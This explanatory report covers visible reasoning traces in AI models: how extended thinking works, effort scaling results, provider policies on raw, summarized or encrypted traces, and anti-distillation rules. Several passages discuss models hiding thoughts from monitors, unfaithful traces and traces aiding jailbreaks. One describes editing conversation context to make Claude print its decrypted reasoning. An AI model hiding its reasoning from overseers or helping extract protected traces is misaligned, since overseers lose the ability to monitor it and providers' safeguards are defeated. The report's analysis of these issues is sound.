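# Visible reasoning traces in deployed AI models: do they help anyone find out why extended thinking works?

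## How extended thinking works and what a user can see of it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called the chain of thought or trace, before it gives its final answer. The trace can be a few lines long for an easy question and tens of thousands of words long for a hard one. OpenAI made such models widely available on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini. Willison (2024) pointed out the same day, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that OpenAI had trained the models for chain of thought and hid the resulting text from users.

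Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took the opposite course in February 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a mode called extended thinking, a name that also fits other developers' equivalent modes, and let users read the trace as the model wrote it. Its reasons included trust and alignment research. By late 2026 most closed models (those whose developers don't release the parameters) return only a summary of the trace or none of its text. A trace reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and models usually answer hard questions better when they produce one. These facts don't establish that reading a trace will show where the improvement comes from.

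### From single tokens to a trace

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Software samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The model computes each step only from the text so far, including the text it has just written.

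Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for developers, uses the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 as its example. In the thinking text, the model divides and keeps the remainder each time: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21. A model that replied immediately would have to get to 21 from the question alone. After writing the first line, the model can use 147 as input, so the next step is an easy division. Each token of the trace also requires another run of the network, so a longer trace means more computation before the answer begins.

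Write $q$ for the question, $z$ for the trace and $a$ for the answer. The model draws a trace and then draws an answer given both the question and that trace, so that its overall chance of giving answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_z P(z \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, z)$$

Thinking helps if the model tends to write traces after which it is likely to give the right answer. Ordinary language models do this to some extent when a user asks them to work step by step. Reasoning models differ in that their training rewards writing such traces.

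That training is a form of reinforcement learning. Developers start with a model that has already learnt to predict text and give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, each consisting of a trace followed by an answer. In the simplest scheme, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The training program then adjusts the model to make the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less so. Over many rounds, traces tend to grow longer and include more checks and fresh starts, because attempts with these features more often reach a correct answer.

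The score in this scheme depends only on the final answer. Nobody tells the model what a good trace looks like or requires that a person be able to follow it. Credit also applies to the whole attempt, so a detour that contributed nothing is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Real training runs add other rewards, and closed laboratories publish few details of them. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) explains that the company did not apply its usual character training to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace, to give the model as much leeway as possible in reaching an answer. The company warned users to expect a more detached tone and some wrong or half-baked thoughts.

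### Setting the length

Developers who build on these models have had three kinds of control over how much the model thinks. The first was the effort setting, which lets the developer pick a named level instead of a number. OpenAI added a `reasoning_effort` parameter to the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, and *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) describes it as a control on how long the model thinks before answering. Anthropic adopted effort settings later, with levels from low to max. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, at medium the model may skip thinking for simple queries, at high it thinks on most requests that are likely to benefit, and at max there is no constraint on how long it thinks.

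Anthropic introduced the fixed token budget with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The developer sets a budget of at least 1,024 tokens, and the model thinks on every request. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the budget is a target, and the model may stop well short of it. That makes sense because Anthropic's software writes the budget into the prompt for the model to read. The company suggests starting near the minimum for simple tasks and at 16,000 tokens or more for complex ones, and it warns of diminishing returns.

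Adaptive thinking, the newest of the three, lets the model decide for each request whether to write a trace and how long to make it. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes four effort levels that guide how readily that model, released in early 2026, starts thinking. Anthropic discouraged token budgets on the same generation of models, and its servers reject them for version 4.7 and later.

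Both changes make it harder to measure what thinking does. A token budget applied only to the trace, but effort, as Anthropic defines it, governs the work put into the whole response, including the trace, so a better score at a higher effort level may not come from the extra thinking. On several of the newest Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, developers also cannot switch thinking off, so outsiders cannot make the cleanest comparison, which is between the same model with and without a trace.

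### What more thinking buys

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. It can be serial, where the model writes one longer trace and later steps can build on earlier ones, or parallel, where the model writes many separate traces for the same question and some procedure chooses one answer. The simplest procedure is a majority vote. Another uses a second model to score the attempts.

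Anthropic published results for both in 2025. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \alpha + \beta \log n$$

On such a curve, each doubling of $n$ adds the same number of points. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises accuracy as much as going from 16,000 to 32,000, with a sixteenth as many extra tokens. The relation can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. The model also generally finished before using its full token allowance.

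Anthropic tested parallel sampling on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% with the compute of 256 independent samples, a learned scoring model to choose among them and up to 64,000 thinking tokens. The scoring model kept improving results beyond the point where majority voting stopped helping. The released model did not offer this and wrote one trace per answer. Parallel sampling still matters for explaining extended thinking, because it raises scores without making any single trace longer or better. Some of the benefit of a long trace might also come from repeated tries.

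Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines several benchmarks into a single score called the Intelligence Index. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 with thinking and 60 without on the version of the index in use when the model was released. Ten points was a big difference on that scale, where the leading model at the time scored 73.

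For 2026 models, most of the evidence is scores at different effort levels. Artificial Analysis, in *SpaceXAI*, lists Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, at three levels. Its index has since changed, and *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version as a weighted average of nine evaluations in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The testing firm Vals.ai ran Claude Opus 5 at all five of its effort levels on Vibe Code Bench, a set of programming tasks, and The Decoder reported the scores in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of abstract reasoning, gives the same model's scores on its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how Astra did on a collection of turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. Astra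 has two rows in the table because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, the programs that pass the state of the game to the model and return its moves. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Model and test | Source | none | low | medium | high | xhigh | max |
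|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, Intelligence Index (points) | Artificial Analysis | – | 31 | – | 35 | 35 | – |
| Claude Opus 5, Vibe Code Bench (%) | The Decoder | – | 76.7 | 82 | 89.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC Prize | – | – | – | 88.3 | – | 90.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, Standard (%) | ARC Prize | 35.2 | 17.5 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 59.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter (%) | ARC Prize | 96.7 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.6 |

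Grok 4.7 follows the usual pattern, in which scores rise with more thinking and then level off. Moving from low to high effort raised its score by four points, but doubled the time per task from 10.3 minutes to 20.5 and slightly more than doubled the cost, from $2.92 to $6.18. Moving from high to xhigh added about a quarter to the cost with no visible gain, although scores in whole points could hide a small one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the same pattern across the many systems ARC Prize has tested, with curves "typically showing asymptotic behavior as thinking time increases".

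Claude Opus 5 did its best programming at high effort, and the two more expensive levels scored slightly lower. The gap of a point and a half may be chance, but Vals.ai found a reason for it. At the top levels, the model tended to build more complicated solutions, which contained errors more often. A time limit can also lower scores, because a model that spends longer on each attempt has time for fewer attempts. The drop was larger for Claude Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line, where it scored 49% without thinking and 46% with thinking at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

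In the Standard row, Astra oddly did twice as well with effort set to none as with effort set to low, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. From low upwards the scores climb steadily, and the total cost of the run mostly falls, from a peak of $48,090 at medium to $26,098 at max. Presumably a model that thinks longer before each move wastes fewer moves. In the Provider Adapter row, the scores leave almost no room for more effort to improve them.

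An explanation of why extended thinking works has to account for a gain that is large at first, shrinks as the trace gets longer, and disappears or reverses on some tasks.

### What comes back, and who reads it

A user may receive a reasoning model's trace in one of four forms. The fullest is the raw trace, the text exactly as the model wrote it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned raw traces in 2025, with rare exceptions. When a trace touched on dangerous material such as weapons, Anthropic encrypted that part and told the user that the rest of the trace was unavailable. People who run open-weight models, whose parameters are published, get the raw trace by default.

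A summary is a shorter text that replaces the raw trace. A second model writes it, and the thinking model never receives it. Anthropic says the summary keeps the key ideas. No setting returns the raw text. Some Claude models also write progress updates for the person watching between steps of a longer job, and users see summaries of these too. A developer who instead asks the model to set out its internal reasoning in the answer may be refused, and Anthropic labels this kind of refusal "reasoning_extraction".

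By default, recent Claude models return an encrypted block with no readable text. The block holds the full trace, which only Anthropic's servers can decrypt. The developer's program sends the block back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The developer pays for every token of the trace and can see how many there were.

The published results make it hard to tell how much preserving a trace helps. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI credited its GPT-5.6 Sol model's threefold improvement to the combination of retained reasoning and compaction, which condenses older conversation. Astra's scores suggest that compaction accounts for much of the improvement. Even with effort set to none, where there should be little or no reasoning to retain, changing the harness raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%.

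Finally, a user may receive no reasoning trace at all. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users could neither see its reasoning tokens nor turn them off (Willison, *Grok 4*). Under adaptive thinking, a model may also skip the trace on an easy request, in which case no reasoning is being hidden.

How much a trace can reveal depends as much on who is reading it as on what is displayed. The developer has the raw traces, the parameters and the training records. An outside investigator, such as an academic group or a testing body, has the skill and time to study traces but depends on the developer for access, unless the model is open-weight. The public sees whatever the product shows by default.

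ARC Prize's work during 2026 shows how much an investigator's access to a model's reasoning can vary. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replayed the models' moves alongside their reasoning and could identify where a model had formed a correct hypothesis and then dropped it. A few months later, it could not see Astra's hidden reasoning state, so it worked from the moves and the notes the model carried forward, many of them in a terse algebraic shorthand of the model's own. One entry, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, is an ordered plan for moving parts of a puzzle. Such notes are informative, but they contain only what the model kept for later use, and the thinking that produced them may have looked quite different.

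Two questions are easy to confuse: why writing a trace improves the answer, and whether a person can learn from reading the trace why the model gave that answer. The first is about causes, and an experimenter can make progress on it by cutting, scrambling or replacing parts of the text, even if nobody understands what the text means. The answer to the second may depend on who is reading and which of the four forms they have. In the greatest common divisor example, the same lines answer both questions, because they are the steps that produce 21 and a reader can check each of them. We can't safely assume the same of a 30,000-token trace. When Anthropic first displayed raw traces, it cautioned that models very often make decisions based on factors they do not mention in their traces.

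## What the laboratories have shown, and the reasons they gave

### OpenAI hides the trace and DeepSeek shows it

OpenAI explained why it was hiding o1's trace on the day it released o1-preview. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) says the company could monitor the trace for bad behaviour, such as attempts to manipulate the user, provided that the trace was legible and faithful, meaning that it stated the factors that determined the answer. Monitoring also requires that the model write freely, so OpenAI would not train the trace to follow its content policies or to please users. The worry is that a model trained this way would learn to leave out the revealing text, as *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, explains more fully. But a trace without this training can contain material that a company doesn't want its customers to see, so OpenAI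 decided not to show it.

OpenAI listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring as considerations in its decision to hide the trace. It conceded that this had disadvantages and tried to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. ChatGPT users got a summary of the trace. Developers who used the API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, got neither, although they paid for every hidden token. Willison, who builds software on such models, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to train on its model's reasoning, and he called the policy a big step backwards.

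In the same post, OpenAI did publish o1-preview's traces on several hard problems as a demonstration. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, later recalled that in the company's briefings before the release, watching the trace live was usually what convinced people the model mattered. Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) reproduces Brown's post.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and showed users its whole trace. Asimov's Addendum says this feature was hugely popular and put pressure on Western developers. On 6 February OpenAI's o3-mini began showing a more detailed account of its reasoning. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the change to competition and adds that the earlier, high-level overviews had made it hard for developers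 to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts.

The new text was still not the raw trace, as Brown pointed out. In TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, OpenAI said users had reported that seeing how the model reasons helps them make informed decisions and trust its answers. It said the raw trace would stay hidden because it was hard to understand. This reason is different from the ones OpenAI gave in September 2024, and weaker. Difficulty is a good reason to offer a readable version, but it doesn't explain withholding the original from people willing to work through it.

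### Anthropic's reasons for and against

Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace visible on 24 February 2025 and gave three reasons. First, seeing how the model thinks would make its answers easier to understand and check, and might help users get better ones. Second, it would help with alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. In earlier research, Anthropic had looked for contradictions between a model's private working and what it told the user, as a possible sign of deception. Third, the traces were interesting. Staff with backgrounds in mathematics and physics found them eerily similar to their own way of working through a hard problem, with many branches and repeated checks.

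The same post also described drawbacks. A mild one was the trace's impersonal tone. A serious one was that Anthropic did not know whether the trace was faithful, meaning whether it represented what was going on inside the model. Anthropic added that English words might not be able to describe why a model behaves as it does. Models often left out factors that influenced them, so Anthropic concluded that nobody could use traces from the models of the time to make strong arguments about their safety. Researchers have since tested for such omissions by planting hints in questions.

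Anthropic also had security concerns. Attackers might study the trace to devise better jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Much more speculatively, a model that learnt during training that its thoughts would be displayed might think less predictably or deliberately hide some thoughts. Anthropic expected both problems to worsen as models grew more capable. It called the display a research preview and said it would weigh the pros and cons again for future releases. It did not list copying by competitors, which later became its main argument, among the drawbacks.

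The drawback about faithfulness weakens the reason about trust. If the trace leaves out what determined the answer, a user who believes the answer because the trace looks sensible has been misled. A reader can still treat the trace as an argument and check each step, without believing that the model reached its answer that way. This works for a calculation or a proof, where a valid derivation supports the answer whatever happened inside the network. It works much less well for advice or a judgement about a person, where an unmentioned factor may be what the reader needs to know.

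### Google and Anthropic switch to summaries

Until May 2025, Google showed raw traces for its Gemini models in AI Studio, a website where developers try out prompts, but its API had stopped returning them some months earlier. At its I/O conference that month, Google replaced the raw traces in AI Studio with summaries and began returning summaries through the API.

Developers objected in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum whose opening post drew more than a hundred likes. One developer had used the first paragraph of a trace to see how the model broke down the request, and rewrote the prompt if the model had misunderstood. Users could also see when thousands of tokens of old reasoning had gone wrong and delete them from a long conversation. Others valued the trace because it was blunter than the answer. The model might write in the trace that the user was wrong, then reply with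 polite praise. One contributor pointed out that without the text nobody could check the number of tokens billed. These accounts come from people annoyed enough to post, and nobody in the thread measured how much the traces had helped, but the uses they describe depend on details a summary could easily leave out.

A Google employee replied that very few people read the model's thoughts in the consumer app, so summaries made a better product there. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* identifies him as Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind. Some users suspected that the change had made the answers worse, but he explained that the model still reasons with its full trace and the summary comes afterwards. He largely agreed with the critics about developers. He wrote in the *Massive Regression* thread that Google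 had kept raw traces in AI Studio after removing them from the API because developers used AI Studio, and that it could explore restoring them. He could also imagine raw traces becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems as models do more work in their reasoning steps. Google conceded in another reply that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts.

A summary can also add things. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, another thread on the forum, developers discussed remarks such as "I feel a bit overqualified" in the summarised reasoning. One of them reported seeing such remarks in the summaries but never in the raw traces. If that is right, the summarising model introduced an attitude that was absent from Gemini's own text. This is one user's observation, and people outside Google can't easily check it now because a proper test needs both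 the summary and the raw trace. Asimov's Addendum says more generally that no tools exist for judging how well a summary matches the full trace.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, doubted that most people had lost much. He told VentureBeat that most users can't understand the raw text, and that DeepSeek-R1 produces 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. He added that a cynic might suppose OpenAI hid its traces because people would have noticed how incoherent they were. He thought summaries were likely to be easier to follow but a poor record of how the model solved the problem. He compared them to the explanation a teacher gives after solving a new problem through many false starts, which is meant to help students understand the solution, not to show how the teacher found it.

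Kambhampati and the developers on the forum may disagree less than it seems. Someone checking whether the model noticed an instruction can search the trace for it without understanding all 30 pages. Learning from a trace how the model solved the problem is much harder, and that is what Kambhampati doubted people could do.

Two days after Google's change, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude 4, also with summarized reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude 4* presents this as a minor change, in which a smaller model would condense only the 5% or so of traces that were too long to show in full. Customers who needed raw traces for advanced prompt engineering could ask the sales team for a "Developer Mode". Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) quotes the reason for the summaries, which was to keep the reasoning visible to users "while better securing our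 models". Willison's *Updated Anthropic model comparison table* quotes the developer documentation, which gave the purpose as "preventing misuse". Both phrases are broad enough to cover jailbreaks and copying by competitors.

### From summaries to empty blocks

For most of the following year, developers who turned on thinking in Claude received a summary of it by default. Anthropic changed this with Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). That model and later ones return no readable thinking unless the developer requests a summary. Anthropic says the main benefit of omitting the text is speed, because the answer starts to appear sooner when the server doesn't have to send the thinking first.

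The summaries have also become less detailed. On Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, and Anthropic describes those lines as particularly helpful for prompt engineering. On Claude Mythos Preview, the thinking is condensed from the first token.

Patrick McCanna, a Claude Code user, ran into the new default in mid-2026 when he opened the logs that this programming tool had saved on his computer. McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* reports that the thinking block held an encrypted signature of about 600 characters and no text. He warned others not to promise anyone an audit trail based on these files, since they can record what the agent received and did but not its reasoning. He also understood from the documentation that customers could get the full text under an enterprise agreement. By mid-2026, people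 were already arguing about what Claude Code's hidden thinking had been doing.

According to Anthropic's documentation, no display setting returns the raw trace as of November 2026, though Anthropic may still give some customers access privately. Requests for the internal reasoning can be refused on six recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

Since August 2026 Anthropic has also offered a display option, still in beta, that hides the reasoning and returns only the summarised progress updates. Models write fewer updates at higher effort and in long chains of tool use, so users may see the least on demanding tasks.

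### Distillation and the rules of autumn 2026

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A laboratory may do this with its own models to make a cheaper version. The dispute concerns competitors who collect a model's outputs without permission. A student trained only on questions and answers must find its own way from one to the other. If it also has the traces, it can learn to imitate the working. Write $q_i$, $z_i$ and $a_i$ for the $i$-th question, trace and answer collected from the teacher. A standard training program adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

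$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \left[\log P_\theta(z_i \mid q_i) + \log P_\theta(a_i \mid q_i, z_i)\right]$$

The first term shrinks as the student gives more probability to the tokens of the teacher's trace, and the second shrinks as it gives more to the tokens of the answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace might be thousands of tokens long and the answer three. A provider that withholds the trace removes the first term and most of the text the student could learn from. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* makes the same point without equations, explaining that traces show how a model breaks down a problem, uses a tool or corrects an error.

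Encryption alone had not kept Claude's traces from leaking. When a developer's program sends the encrypted blocks back for the next turn, it also sends the rest of the conversation, which a user could edit first. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user could get Claude to print its decrypted reasoning by editing what came before a thinking block. Anthropic says this was a common and publicly documented method of industrial-scale distillation.

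Under the preserved thinking rules, Anthropic's servers check that a thinking block comes back with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks dropped. In that case the model continues without its earlier reasoning, often using many more tokens. The rule covers everyone using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts.

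Two further restrictions limit which models can read a trace and which accounts can use it. On Anthropic's own API, for example, Fable 5.1 can read the traces of Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't read those of Fable 5.1. This stops a distiller from taking an advanced model's reasoning to a model with weaker safeguards and extracting it there. The second restriction ties traces from four of the newest models to the account that created them, or to accounts linked with it, so distillers can no longer use harvested transcripts on a new account after a ban. Anthropic adds that traces may contain private information, which this restriction protects if someone leaks or shares a transcript. The customer whose information it is can't read the trace either, because the account's requests only let the model read it.

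Anthropic's wider argument is that a model distilled from Claude can acquire its abilities without the safeguards Anthropic has built against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. That is plausible, but measures against distillation also protect Anthropic's business, a consideration OpenAI called "competitive advantage" in 2024. Either motive would lead to the same policy, so we can't infer from the policy how much weight Anthropic gives to safety and how much to its business.

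Anthropic published its first figures on 12 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It claimed its safety system had a false positive rate below 0.1%. It also said Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Earlier accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax concerned more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. At that rate, a single account may not look unusual, so Anthropic also looks for patterns across accounts.

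KultureGeek points out that Anthropic measured these results on its own platform and that nobody has audited them independently. Even a hundredfold fall doesn't show that distillers have given up, since they may have moved to another provider. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

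The restrictions also affect legitimate developers, whose programs often edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation, inserting a reminder or changing the available tools halfway through. Anthropic accepts that these uses are legitimate and offers its own replacements, but several developers have had to rewrite working software. Since 24 September it has also charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers, to make repeated extraction attempts expensive. Even with an error rate under one in a thousand, some customers will pay for harmless requests that were blocked. Anthropic says it has given up revenue too, by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

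### Who shows what in late 2026

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) tabulates what seven providers exposed in March 2026. Most of the table is consistent with what the providers have said, but it wrongly lists Anthropic as exposing raw reasoning through the API for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's documentation described summaries when Claude 4 came out, and its November 2026 documentation says the same of every model it covers. The mistake may come from the paper's definition of raw reasoning, which includes text that a provider returns in a dedicated field such as `thinking`. Anthropic returns its summaries in a field with that name.

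The table below corrects that entry and adds gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models.

| Provider and models | Through the API | In an app | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted models | Summary | Summary | Chen and colleagues, March 2026; consistent with OpenAI's gpt-oss guide |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Raw trace for whoever runs the model | OpenAI advises a filtered summary | OpenAI's gpt-oss guide, undated |
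| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and later | No text by default, summary on request | Summary | Anthropic, November 2026 (API); McCanna, mid-2026 (Claude Code) |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 and earlier Claude 4 models | Summary | Summary | Anthropic, November 2026 (API); Chen and colleagues, March 2026 (app) |
| Google, Gemini | Summary | Summary | Chen and colleagues, March 2026; Google's forum posts, May 2025 |
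| xAI, Grok 3 and 4 | None | Summary | Chen and colleagues, March 2026 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Raw trace | Raw trace | Chen and colleagues, March 2026; TechTalks, February 2025 |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Raw trace | Raw trace | Chen and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Mistral, Magistral | Raw trace | Raw trace | Chen and colleagues, March 2026 |

Some entries are less reliable than others. Those for xAI, Qwen and Mistral come only from Chen and colleagues, and any of these companies may have changed its policy since March. Google's own account dates from May 2025, when it was still considering whether to bring raw traces back to AI Studio. The table shows fairly clearly that the American providers hide raw traces from users of their hosted models, and that the providers that show them are in China and France.

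Gpt-oss is an exception on the American side. Because it is an open-weight model, there is no practical way to hide the trace from the person running it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes the raw trace as intended for that person's analysis and safety research. The model also needs its trace to use tools properly, because it can call a tool in the middle of its reasoning. But OpenAI tells anyone who builds a chat service on gpt-oss not to show the raw trace to end users, because it might contain harmful content or reveal instructions the operator meant to keep private. OpenAI recommends doing what it does in its own products, where a second model summarizes the trace and blocks harmful material.

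OpenAI's advice for gpt-oss lets researchers and developers read the full reasoning traces and gives the public an edited version, whereas the policies for hosted models treat both groups alike. Sharing the full traces poses little risk to OpenAI because it has already given the model away, which leaves little for anyone to steal through distillation.

### Which reasons require a public raw trace

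Nearly all the reasons for and against showing traces are compatible with letting some people outside the company, but not everyone, see the raw text.

The argument from trust comes closest to requiring public display, because users can't check reasoning they can't read. OpenAI said of o3-mini that a summary might be enough, but that is true only if the summary keeps the mistakes. A summary that turns a muddled derivation into a clean one would make a wrong answer more convincing. Users can't tell whether this has happened, but an outside body with access to both the reasoning and the summary could measure how often it does and publish the result.

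Debugging only requires showing each trace to the developer who made the request. The conflict with preventing distillation is hardest to avoid here, because distillers have developer accounts too. Any trace Anthropic returns to its paying customers also goes to the thousands of fake customers among them. Vetting customers first, as the Developer Mode of 2025 presumably did, would help large companies much more than someone like McCanna, who wanted to inspect a weekend's logs.

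For alignment research, the developer's own access can be enough. Anthropic's researchers can compare a model's private reasoning with its answers even if the public sees neither. Outsiders who want to verify the company's reports also need access, but they are a much smaller group than the public. Asimov's Addendum proposes graduated disclosure, with full traces for businesses that use AI in critical work, sufficient data for safety researchers and auditable records for regulators. The proposal leaves open who would decide which applicants qualify.

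OpenAI's argument from monitoring requires the developer to leave the trace untrained, but it does not strictly require hiding it. Hiding the trace makes it easier to leave untrained, because a company whose customers read it every day will be tempted to tidy it up. Anthropic resisted that temptation, at least briefly, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose trace it displayed without character training. The experiment ended after three months with the next generation of models, too soon to tell whether commercial pressure would have led Anthropic to train the trace.

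Anthropic's speculative worry that models might hide thoughts they expect someone to read is an even weaker reason to keep traces secret. A model could learn from its training that the developer reads its traces, just as it could learn that the public does. If the worry is justified, the monitoring that secrecy is supposed to protect is also at risk.

The remaining reasons justify only limited restrictions. Harmful content is a reason to filter traces. Tone, clutter and slow responses are reasons to hide the trace by default and let people switch it on. Google's remark that few people read traces in its app is a good argument for that default, but it isn't evidence about those who do read them. A laboratory could satisfy the interest that Anthropic described by publishing a selection of traces, as OpenAI did with o1. A few dozen traces would be of little use to someone trying to distill the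 model.

No laboratory said it showed the trace to help people find out why extended thinking works. To find that out, an experimenter would have to alter the trace and give it back to the model, not just read it. Anthropic requires developers to return thinking blocks unmodified, and it ignores any text they insert into an empty one. Outsiders therefore couldn't run such experiments on Claude through the normal API even if they had the raw text. They can run them on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen or gpt-oss, but then have to judge how far the results apply to the closed models.

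## Theory: why writing out steps could improve answers

A reasoning model receives no new information about a problem while it writes its trace, unless it calls a tool. The question and the model's parameters stay the same, so it isn't obvious why the extra text should lead to a better answer. Theorists have proposed several explanations. Writing may let the model carry out more steps in sequence, join facts that rarely appear together in its training data, replace one hard choice with several easy ones, or catch its own mistakes. A long trace could do all of these at once, but the explanations have different implications for which questions should benefit and how much the wording of the trace matters.

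### A fixed amount of work per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what mathematicians have proved about them. Each layer takes a list of vectors, one for every token so far, and produces a new list of the same length. Attention lets each position draw on the current and earlier positions, and a small network processes each position separately. The number of layers is the same for hard questions as for easy ones.

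A layer's output at one position can feed only into higher layers, at that position or later ones, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. Once a result reaches the top layer, the model can return it to the bottom only by writing it as a token.

The greatest common divisor example from Anthropic's documentation shows why that matters. The method in it, Euclid's algorithm, repeatedly applies one rule to a pair of numbers:

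$$(a, b) \to (b,\; a \bmod b)$$

where $a \bmod b$ is the remainder when $a$ is divided by $b$. When the remainder is 0, the last number used as a divisor is the answer. For 1071 and 462, each division after the first depends on earlier results:

| Step | Numbers it needs | Division | Remainder it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1071 and 462 | 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147 | 147 |
| 2 | 462 and 147 | 462 = 3 × 147 + 21 | 21 |
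| 3 | 147 and 21 | 147 = 7 × 21 + 0 | 0 |

The second division can't start until the first has produced 147, and the third needs both 147 and 21. A model that answers immediately therefore has to do all three divisions one after another within its layers.

A large model might manage three. Longer numbers need more divisions, up to five for every digit of the smaller number, so the divisions eventually outnumber the model's layers. The model would then need a method with fewer sequential steps. Nobody knows whether a highly parallel method for finding the greatest common divisor exists, so the example illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it. Theorists base their proofs on problems whose difficulty they understand better.

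### What the theorems prove

The proofs compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many operations have to happen one after another. Theorists sort problems into classes by how size and depth must grow with $n$, the length of the input. "Polynomial" below means growing no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

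- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. These circuits can't even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.
- TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These circuits can count.
- NC¹ allows the depth to grow with $\log n$ but restricts each gate to two inputs. It includes following a finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and switches between a fixed number of states. The sets of strings that such machines can recognise are the regular languages.
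- L contains the problems a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with $\log n$.
- P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.
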